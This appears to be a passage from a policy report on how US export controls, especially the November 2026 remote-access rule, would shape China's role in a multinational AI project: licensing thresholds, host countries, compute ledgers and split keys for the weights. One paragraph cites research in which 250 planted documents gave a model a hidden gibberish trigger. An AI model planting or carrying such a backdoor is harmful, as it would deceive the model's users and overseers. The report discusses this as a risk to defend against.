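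None of the entries requires a new Act of Congress. BIS created all of these controls through regulations, and it can relax them the same way.

### If China only pays and votes

Suppose several governments set up an AI project with headquarters in the Netherlands and data centres there and in Texas. China pays a fifth of the costs and has a fifth of the votes. It sends no engineers, can't use the computers, and receives no chips or model weights.

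Paying money into the project and voting on its budget or on whether to release a model are not exports from the United States. On these facts, none of the controls in the table would prevent China from being a member. The project could buy the newest Nvidia chips for use in Texas, and for use in the Netherlands under whatever rules applied to Dutch customers.

The position would be less clear if the project did work for Chinese companies. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply a data centre with AI chips if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to or for companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in China. A fifth of the votes would not make China the project's parent, but BIS also expects data centres to check whether their customers have any direct or indirect Chinese owners. A cautious project would ask BIS for a written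 opinion before it opened, particularly if it planned to train models that Chinese companies would use.

China's share and the location of the headquarters therefore matter a good deal. If the project were headquartered in Shanghai or controlled by a Chinese organisation, even an H200 for its Dutch data centre would face a presumption of denial. The January rule keeps that policy for Chinese-controlled organisations outside China. The odd result is that BIS would consider the same sale more favourably if the data centre were in China.

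China would also have to be careful about what its representatives learned. They could safely receive a budget or a summary of a model's risks. Detailed instructions for making the chips could count as controlled technology, whether an engineer shared them at a meeting or by email. If the project were an American company rather than an intergovernmental organisation, Washington could also review China's stake under US foreign investment rules, which are separate from the export controls.

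### If the project places a data centre in China

If the same project wanted 100,000 H200s for a data centre in China, Nvidia would have to be willing to resume sales. It would then apply to BIS and show that the order did not delay American customers and that total Chinese purchases of H200s remained within the 50 percent limit. The project would have no allowance of its own, so it would compete for chips with Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese buyers.

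The chips would travel through the United States, where a laboratory would test samples and customs would collect the 25 percent tariff. Beijing would have to allow them into the mainland. The data centre would then have to prevent military users and Entity List organisations from accessing the chips, including remotely. Because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, BIS could ask for convincing evidence that the data centre was doing so.

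If the data centre rented computing power to the project's members, it would have to promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence without BIS's permission. If a model trained in China was meant to go to every member, the application would have to name every recipient. A government that joined later might need BIS's permission to receive a model that the project already owned.

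The project also couldn't solve a shortage by moving H200s from the Netherlands to China, because this would be a re-export, which BIS would review with a presumption of denial. The project couldn't install Blackwell chips under the January rule either. BIS could make an exception for one shipment, but a data centre that needed better chips every few years would require a lasting change of policy.

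Nobody would have to sell China chipmaking tools for the data centre. It would need processors with memory already inside them, servers and spare parts, but not design software or chip factory machines. BIS could therefore license the entire data centre and still refuse tools to Chinese factories. The first three forms of participation don't require selling China chips or tools, although large-scale remote access would need a licence. China also wouldn't need to receive any chips or tools to contribute computers it had already built, if US rules allowed the project to use them.

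This separation matters because factories can go on making chips for years after a country leaves an agreement, which is the danger Scher and colleagues saw in selling tools. A shipment of H200s gives China a known amount of computing power, and the next shipment requires another decision. A government that wanted to include China but keep control could sell it chips first and leave the tool restrictions in place.

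### Who could relax the controls

BIS can quickly license a single transaction or change the rule for many. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, because US law exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. BIS could tighten its policy just as fast, so a joint project that needed chips for ten years could not rely on the rule staying the same.

Export control decisions often come from above BIS. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, and BIS wrote the rule in January. The agency's press release for the November rule stated that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). A joint project would therefore need the president's support even for licences that BIS has the legal power to grant. For tools from the Netherlands or Japan, it would also need the support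 of those governments.

Congress doesn't have to approve any of this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gives the executive branch broad authority over exports. It is less clear how far BIS can tighten controls on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority over remote access. On 18 November 2026, WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. If a court decided that BIS needed this law to restrict remote access, such access could become easier without any decision to relax the controls.

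Other bills would reduce the executive's freedom to make concessions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips to China, roughly as it reviews major arms sales. A president who wanted to supply a data centre in China would then have to get each licence past Congress, but the law would not affect a project in which China only paid and voted.

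The MATCH Act would write restrictions on chipmaking tools into law and press allies to adopt the same ones, so BIS could no longer offer China tools simply by changing a regulation. The Chip Security Act would take away less of BIS's discretion. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, which might even help a joint project show that its chips were where it claimed.

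Bills can move quickly at the end of a session, so anyone planning around these three will need to check their current status in Congress's records. Any that have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

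## Remote access to chips outside China under the November 2026 rule

A joint project could give its Chinese members computing power without sending them any chips. They would log in to a data centre in, say, the Netherlands, run their programs there and download the results. The other members could monitor the chips and cut off anyone who misused them. For years this would not have required an export licence, because BIS did not treat remote use of a computer as an export.

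BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reason, which was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS applied similar reasoning to programs on American servers, which foreigners could use remotely as long as they couldn't download them and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

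Both opinions came long before companies rented thousands of chips to train language models. A user who trains a model on rented chips can't keep using the chips if their owner objects, but he can download the finished model, which may be worth more to him than the chips.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to almost any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This covered purchases through a subsidiary in Singapore, as BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). But the 2023 rule did not mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared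 they could rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed a lot of this to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but he did not estimate their share. The import rankings can't be used to work it out either, because they also count chips that smugglers later moved into China. It's therefore fairly clear that Chinese companies rented a great deal of computing power abroad, but much less clear what fraction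 of their total computing power this was.

BIS first responded with a warning in May 2025, when it told suppliers to be suspicious of any data centre in the world that trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models with such uses could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Data centres could still rent chips to Chinese customers if they had no reason to suspect a military purpose. The November 2026 rule can require a licence even when the customer is an ordinary business.

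### What section 744.24 requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS intends it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, 2026). It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments. The comment period ends around the middle of January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule. The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24.

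Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power "to or for" companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

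"Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier must ask the data centre about its customers and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships. A joint project would therefore have to disclose its members to buy chips from Nvidia.

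The 12 million TPP limit applies to the combined total for all the Chinese companies using a data centre. It also applies across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". If a project gave Chinese companies 500 H200s in Rotterdam and another 500 in Hamburg, each site would be below the limit. But if software let users treat the two sites as a single pool, the total would be about 15.8 million TPP, and the supplier would need a licence.

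The obligation continues after delivery. If a Dutch data centre buys chips for European customers and rents them to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its permission even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that the operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review explains that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this in advance.

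Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer after 90 days. A new project would have no grace period, and if it rented space from an existing operator, it would want to know whether that operator had its licence.

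BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it has not explained what it will consider. This is still more favourable than its policy on shipping chips to China. BIS would normally refuse to let a Chinese company import Nvidia's newest chips, but it might let the same company use them in a Dutch data centre.

The one notable exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products and content or suggest them to users. A Chinese shopping site can run such a system on any number of chips outside China, as long as the supplier files a report with BIS and the site uses the computing power for nothing else. The exception wouldn't help an AGI project, because the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

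The October 2023 requirement also remains in force, and BIS now interprets it more broadly. The agency considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them directly or indirectly, or if it is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. The test applies to data centres of any size. If a Chinese company were the main user of a data centre with 400 H200s, the supplier would need a licence even though the company might have access to only about 6 million TPP.

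BIS maintains that the requirement has always had this meaning, and it told companies that had violated it to report themselves, even if they had understood it more narrowly. A National Law Review article treats the interpretation as new and BIS's claim as hard to take seriously. For a joint project, a licence would be safer than relying on a favourable reading of the rules, because BIS might later adopt a stricter reading and apply it retroactively.

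### How many chips the threshold allows

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H200s that Chinese companies can use without a licence is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

They can therefore use 757 of them, and the next one takes them over the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips, which have a higher TPP. National Law Review has estimated it for several of Nvidia's products:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Share of a 100,000-chip data centre |
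|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 0.76% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.33% |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.22% |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a Chinese company could use three racks without a licence but not four. Unless BIS raises the threshold, Chinese companies will be able to use fewer chips without a licence with each new generation.

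The limit is also low compared with earlier US policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have let suppliers send a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised suppliers to look closely at data centres that used more than 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new limit would use only about one megawatt.

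That is still enough for serious research. With 757 H200s, a developer could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in a little under eight months. In five or six weeks, the chips would perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues want to ban training runs. Because the threshold measures computing power at any one time, a Chinese company could use its 757 chips all year, but presumably could not use 100,000 chips for an hour each week, even though that would be less computing in total.

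For a full member of a joint project, though, the threshold is very low. If China paid for a fifth of a data centre with 100,000 H200s, it might expect to use 20,000 of them. Those chips total about 317 million TPP, or 26 times what the rule allows without a licence.

### Whether a consortium with a Chinese member needs a licence

Suppose the project described earlier, which has sites in the Netherlands and Texas and gets a fifth of its money from China, has 100,000 B300s at its Dutch site and now includes a Chinese company among its members. If the company reserves 200 chips for its own research, it has access to 10.8 million TPP, and that access doesn't require anyone to get a licence. If it reserves 300, it has access to 16.2 million TPP, and the supplier has to apply for a licence.

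It's harder to say what counts when the members train one model together. The Chinese company might have no account on the computers and only receive the finished model. BIS addresses a similar case in the rule's preamble, the introduction in which an agency explains its regulation. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the requirement to data centres whose customer is not Chinese but is training models for a Chinese company, is "participating in" such training, or is "providing" models to one.

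A consortium that trained a model for all its members, including a Chinese company, would fit this description quite well, because it would be the customer and would be training the model partly for the Chinese company. It wouldn't help the project to argue that only a fifth of the computing was for its Chinese member, in proportion to what that member had paid, because a fifth of the data centre's 5.4 billion TPP is still 90 times the threshold.

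The project would have a stronger case if the Chinese company paid and voted but received neither the model nor any computing time, because it would then be hard to say that the project was training the model for that company. The project would still have to be careful about sales, since the preamble, read literally, could cover even a project with no Chinese members that sold its model to Alibaba. It isn't clear whether a project "provides" a model if it keeps the weights and only lets Chinese customers query the model over the internet. The rule removed a separate control on exporting model weights, which had never been enforced, but this did not settle what "providing" a model means.

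The older requirement creates another problem because it applies to chips that a Chinese company buys "directly or indirectly". A company that contributed a fifth of the money for the chips might count as an indirect buyer. If so, the project would face a presumption of denial for the newest chips instead of case-by-case review. The project could reduce the risk by spending the Chinese contribution on buildings and salaries, though BIS might reply that this freed other members' money for chips.

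#### Ministries and universities

A ministry or university, rather than a company, might represent China, and it is not settled whether the threshold applies to either. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both describe the covered users as "companies". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities", which would ordinarily include a university and perhaps a ministry.

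A reasonable argument supports the narrower reading. The EAR define "person" to include government agencies and other organisations, and BIS used that word when it told data centres to check who owned or controlled their customers. If BIS had wanted the threshold to cover everyone, it could have written "persons" there too.

The argument for the wider reading is that the narrower one would defeat the rule's purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance. BIS would worry at least as much about a Chinese government laboratory with 100,000 chips as about an online shop with 1,000, and it would probably not accept that the laboratory was exempt because it wasn't a business. The rule also lets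 BIS inform an individual supplier or data centre that a particular transaction needs a licence, so BIS could require one without settling which reading is correct.

Even if a ministry did not count as a company, the project might still need a licence if the ministry was likely to pass the model on to Chinese developers. BIS could then say that the project was training the model for those developers. A promise to keep the model inside the ministry might help, but the project would have to persuade BIS that China would honour that promise.

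#### If China joins later

The rule makes it difficult for a project to start with allied members, buy its chips without a licence and admit China afterwards. Once Chinese companies gained access above the threshold, the use of the chips would have changed, and the project itself would need BIS's permission. By then it would have spent billions of dollars on a data centre that it might not be allowed to use as planned.

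The supplier might even need a licence from the start. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, openly invites China to join. If Chinese membership was already highly probable when Nvidia shipped the chips, and membership came with enough computing power, BIS could say that Nvidia knew how the project would use them. The founders would be safer agreeing with Washington in advance on the conditions under which China could join, and applying for a licence that includes those conditions.

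### Chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. As National Law Review explains, it restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving chips from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas is none of these. In the preamble, BIS refers to "data centers outside of the United States". So a Chinese company could apparently use far more than 12 million TPP in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section, although BIS would consider the same use in the Netherlands a risk that required its approval.

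An American data centre still could not ignore who its users were. The EAR restrict American support for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, and BIS's May 2025 call for suspicion covered data centres "wherever located". Chinese users' downloads of software or technical data from Texas could also be exports, even though their use of the chips was not.

It's also unclear whether BIS would count chips in the United States towards the threshold if the project linked its two sites. Suppose Chinese members used 1,000 B300s in Texas and 50 in the Netherlands. The chips in the Netherlands alone would be well below the threshold, but the threshold applies across linked data centres. If BIS counted the chips in Texas, even a small shipment to the Netherlands would need a licence. A project that wanted to rely on the American exemption should therefore keep the Chinese members' computers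 separate from its foreign sites, or ask BIS first.

Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). Because the bill covers access to chips rather than their shipment abroad, it might also let BIS regulate data centres in Texas. It had not become law by 18 November and, like the other pending chip bills, will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends.

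BIS's authority to restrict remote access without such a law seems most doubtful for data centres that already have their chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires some of them to get a licence but doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS probably has clearer authority to attach conditions to new shipments, since it has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods. A joint project would mostly buy new chips, so a court case probably wouldn't help it much.

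### Choosing a host country

The project would also have to consider whether its chips needed a licence simply because of where they were going.

| Host | Licence because of the location | Licence for Chinese companies to use more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, because there is no export | Apparently not |
| Most close allies, such as the Netherlands | No | Yes, case by case |
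| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Yes, case by case, unless the recipient is American | Yes, case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Usually, with a presumption of approval | Yes, case by case |

An allied country is the simplest foreign host. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. If China took no part in the project's computing, a site in the Netherlands, for example, could buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it.

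In Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, the project would need a licence even without a Chinese member. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. It will consider how well the country enforces export controls and how closely it works with BIS. Malaysia may be trying to improve its position. Its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department may also impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion.

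The project might avoid the location licence in these five countries by using a data centre owned by an American company, such as Microsoft. Shipments to American recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. But Chinese members would still need a licence to use more than 12 million TPP there, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

The United Arab Emirates has better terms. BIS eased its controls on the country in July 2026 and now presumes it will approve most chip shipments. Some buyers need no licence, but only if BIS has approved the recipient and every end user by name. A project whose Chinese members used the computers would probably not qualify, and even if it did, it would have to apply under section 744.24.

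Legally, the United States is the easiest place to give Chinese members large amounts of computing power, but it may not suit the project's other members. Bostrom and Forethought both want to spread data centres over several countries so that the US government can't easily take over the project. If all the Chinese computing took place in Texas, China would have to trust the US government not to seize the chips or switch them off. A Dutch data centre would give the other members more control, but the US government would first have to license China's use of it.

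## How China could contribute compute without receiving chips

Remote access would let Chinese members use the project's computers without any controlled chips going to China, but the other members would expect something in return. China would want proof that it was getting the computing time it had paid for, since the computers would be abroad.

### What China could put in

Money is the simplest contribution. The project could spend it on data centres outside China, and China would learn little beyond the budget. Forethought expects the biggest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if present trends continue, so a tenth of the cost would be $100 billion. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ByteDance and Alibaba have already applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned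 the applications without acting on them. The US government might be more willing to accept Chinese money in a data centre run by other governments, but BIS's response gives little reason for optimism.

China could instead pay for electricity. A data centre with 100,000 H200s would draw about 150 megawatts, including cooling, and use 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $105 million. If the chips, servers, network and building cost $4 billion and lasted five years, electricity would make up about 12 percent of the annual cost. China could therefore cover a tenth of the total by paying most of the electricity bill.

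Chinese companies could also build the power plant or supply its transformers and batteries. But whoever runs the power supply can see when the computers are busy and can cut their power. Letting a rival build the data centre would be riskier. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. A careful project might accept Chinese transformers after inspecting them, but hire builders from other countries.

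Chinese researchers could contribute data, or tests of whether a model would help someone make weapons or break into computers. This work is hard to price, since a good set of test questions may cost little to write and still keep the project from releasing a dangerous model. A test of knowledge about biological weapons would also show the project what Chinese experts know, and the results would show China where the model is weak. Contributed data could also be used for sabotage. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase. Models with 13 billion parameters were as vulnerable as much smaller ones.

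Finally, China could offer time on its own chips. This would give the project computing power it could not buy from Nvidia, and would keep those chips from a Chinese national programme for as long as the project used them. However, the project would have to send its programs, and perhaps its models, to computers under Chinese control. China would also have to disclose how well its chips perform and how many it can spare, which Beijing may prefer to keep secret.

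### The warning about Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, might break US law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples but covers any chip from a Chinese designer that is powerful enough to fall under export control class 3A090.

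BIS believes these chips probably fall under the foreign direct product rule. If so, the designer needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to deliver the finished chips, even within China. Involving certain Entity List companies would also have required a licence. BIS concludes that, without all the necessary licences, the chips are probably the product of a violation.

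General Prohibition 10 of the EAR extends the consequences of a violation to later buyers and users. Among other things, it forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. An AI project that lost those privileges could lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

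BIS's old advice that remote computing is not an export would be little help here, because General Prohibition 10 also covers use. A Dutch engineer who ran a program on Ascend chips in Shanghai would arguably be using them, and a project that gave China credit for the time might be financing them. BIS promises not to prosecute people who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do. Anyone else should ask the supplier to confirm that it had permission for both the design files and the finished chip, though BIS's reasoning implies that few suppliers could.

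It is unclear whether BIS still applies the guidance in the same form. Its summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention Ascend chips. Even if BIS withdrew the guidance, General Prohibition 10 would remain in force because it is part of the regulations. A project would need written authorisation for the particular Chinese data centre and the work planned there. The US government could grant this without sending China any chips, but it would be approving the use of chips that it suspects Chinese companies of making illegally.

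### What Chinese-made chips could do

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips, using 13.2 trillion tokens of text. That takes about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. Other developers may find it harder to train on Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on them and had gone back to Nvidia's.

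China may also have few large clusters of its own chips to spare. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, because Chinese companies rent chips in much larger clusters than they build from domestic ones. It calls these figures illustrative.

Training one model on Ascend and Nvidia chips together would be harder than using either kind alone. Developers would have to write and tune much of the software twice. The faster chips would also wait for the slower ones, because in ordinary training all the chips process a batch of text and combine their corrections to the parameters before starting the next batch.

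Sending data between distant sites adds another delay. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs 16 seconds to send it. If the chips process a batch in 10 seconds, they will be idle for longer than they compute.

Distributed training avoids this problem by having each site work alone for hundreds of batches before the sites combine their results. Sites that combined results every 500 batches would wait 16 seconds about every 83 minutes. Prime Intellect, a US company, used this approach in late 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents, and reported that the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing. In 2025, Google researchers tested a similar method on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it performed better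 relative to ordinary training as the models grew. These results are encouraging, but the scale was small. Training Prime Intellect's model took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

Even if the method worked at any scale, it would not suit a project that wanted to keep its model out of China. Each site normally holds a complete copy of the model, so a site in Shanghai would have the weights.

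The same problem arises if the Chinese chips only run the model, because running it requires the weights. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on answers that contributors' computers around the world had generated. The computers could work at their own pace over ordinary internet connections, but they had to download each new version of the model.

Chinese-made chips would therefore be most useful for work that doesn't involve the project's own weights, such as testing safety methods on small models or running a published Chinese model to generate practice problems in mathematics. The project would send instructions to Shanghai and get files back.

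The project would still have to check that China had done the work it claimed credit for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre keep a register of everything its chips do, and that inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs in another data centre that all sides trust. They concede that this trusted data centre would be hard to set up. For this project, it would probably also need Huawei's Ascend chips, because different kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently and may not produce identical results. The project would then need BIS's permission to use Huawei's chips for checking as well as for the original work.

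### How much access Chinese participants could have

In return for their contributions, Chinese participants could use the project's computers outside China. With the most restricted access, they would send questions to a model and receive answers, while the weights stayed in the data centre. The project could record the questions and refuse dangerous ones. It would also have to limit how many questions participants could send, because a developer with millions of answers can train another model to imitate them (distillation).

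Safety researchers often need to do more than ask questions. The project could let them submit a program, which its staff would read and then run on isolated computers, returning only the results. The project would have to limit the size of those results so that a program couldn't secretly copy out the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so copying it out at 10 megabytes a day would take about 274 years. A valuable training method might fit on one page, so staff would also have to check the results for that kind of information.

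Chinese researchers might not want the staff to see their test questions, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area inside the processor that could keep the questions secret. It would run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's data. Some Nvidia chips have this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government. China would also have to trust an American company's hardware.

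At the highest level of access, participants would handle the weights directly. They could modify the model and study its internals, which is valuable for safety research, but they could also copy the weights. A project that wanted Chinese researchers to help make the model safe, without letting them copy it, would have to limit them to approved jobs.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Several governments can also divide control of the weights so that none can use them alone. Forethought wants the consent of two-thirds of its nine founders, which means six of them. One way to arrange this is to encrypt the weights and split the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of this form:

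f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key, and the project chooses the other five coefficients at random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to calculate k, but five can't learn anything about it, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points. In practice the calculation uses only remainders after division by a large prime number, because with ordinary arithmetic, five founders could rule out some keys.

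The project could even give China one of the points needed to open the model's weights. A single point reveals nothing about the model, so this would add little security risk. If ten members each held one point and opening the weights took seven, China could not open them alone or stop the other nine from doing so.

Protecting the weights while the model runs remains an unsolved problem. Ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so once the founders combine their points to recover the key, the decrypted weights sit in the data centre's memory. The host government could force its way in and copy them, and it would not need the key again. Limiting the founders' consent to a day at a time or using their kill switches would not remove that copy.

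Known methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for the largest models. The project could instead split the model across sites in different countries. Each site would run its part and pass the result to the next, so no site would hold all the weights. With nine sites and a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, each token (a word or part of a word) would take at least 0.45 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take at least seven and a half minutes. That might be acceptable for a few important questions, but it would severely limit everyday use.

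Protected processors would be much faster, because they decrypt the weights only inside the chip. But the host government holds the machines and can take them apart, so the processors would have to withstand the kind of attacker that Scher and Thiergart worry about. For now, splitting the key protects a stored model much better than a running one.

### A ledger for a member that pays 10 percent

Suppose China pays 10 percent of the cost of a Dutch data centre with 100,000 H200s. The project keeps 80 percent of the computing time to train its own model and divides the other 20 percent among the members in proportion to their payments. China therefore gets a quota of 2 percent of the total, which it assigns to Chinese companies for approved jobs.

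The project can measure the quota in TPP-hours, by multiplying the TPP of the chips that a job reserves by the number of hours it reserves them. In a year, China would get

0.02 × 100,000 × 15,832 × 8,760 ≈ 277 billion TPP-hours

This is the same as having 2,000 chips all year. The companies might begin with three jobs:

| Job | Chips | Hours | TPP while running | Charge in TPP-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
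| A: safety tests | 500 | 200 | 7.9 million | 1.58 billion |
| B: training a small model | 300 | 100 | 4.7 million | 0.47 billion |
| C: a short experiment on many chips | 2,000 | 10 | 31.7 million | 0.32 billion |

Together, these jobs would use less than 1 percent of the quota. If A finished before B started, both would stay below the November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP. If they overlapped, the companies would be using 800 chips totalling 12.7 million TPP, and the project would need a licence. Job C would cross the threshold by itself, although it costs the least. The project would therefore have to record both TPP-hours, to show that China was getting its share, and the TPP in use at each moment, to show that the project was obeying US law.

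The software that assigns jobs to chips could refuse to give Chinese companies more than 757 H200s at once. But they could then use at most 105 billion TPP-hours a year, or 38 percent of what China had paid for, and the project would need a licence to provide the rest. Relying on the companies to stay below 757 chips without a limit would be unwise, because Holland & Knight describe the threshold as applying to the computing power that a data centre "provides access to". An unused right to 2,000 chips might therefore count.

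Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would also help a joint project, because inspectors could count the separated chips. It's less clear how BIS would count a chip that serves Chinese and Dutch users at the same time. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on how BIS adds up computing power.

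If the project also trained its main model partly for a Chinese company, BIS might count the other 80 percent of the data centre as well.

China would want to check the ledger for itself. It could submit jobs whose running time it already knew and compare the charges with what it expected. The project could also let Chinese inspectors count the chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart recommend for verifying that chips stay where their owner declared them. These measures need no new technology, but the host government would have to let the inspectors in.

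### ITER's way of counting contributions

The members of ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in France, contribute mostly by supplying components. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each provide about 9 percent of the construction, and the European Union provides the rest. Before a member makes a component, ITER assigns the component a value in a unit of account originally worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. The member receives that much credit for supplying the component, whatever it costs to make.

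An AI project could do the same for transformers or a set of safety tests. China would not have to reveal its costs, and the other members would not have to pay if it spent more than planned.

Computing time is harder to value in advance. A magnet that meets its specification can serve for the whole experiment, but an hour on a particular chip loses value as better chips appear, so the project would have to revise the credit regularly. The project also could not base the credit on TPP alone. An Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths of the TPP of an H200, but if it ran the project's programs at half the H200's speed, an hour on it should earn half the credit. The members could agree on a set of test programs to measure this, though China would try to make its chips look good on them.

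ITER's members also deliver their components to France, where the project can keep them if a member stops cooperating. But Chinese-made computers in China would stay under the Chinese government's control. Moving them to the Netherlands would solve that problem but not the legal one, because the project would still be using chips that BIS suspects of having an illegal origin.

All of ITER's members can use its scientific results, even though most pay for only about a tenth of the work. In the example above, by contrast, China pays for 10 percent of the computers, gets 2 percent of their time, and never receives the weights of the model trained on them. Beijing would probably consider this a bad deal unless it could also use the finished model extensively or received a good share of the profits.

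## Chinese staff, technical knowledge and model weights

China would probably want some of its researchers inside a joint project, to learn from it and to check that the other members kept their promises. They could work in London or California without any chips going to China. But US export law controls knowledge as well as goods, so it covers some of what their colleagues could tell them.

### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

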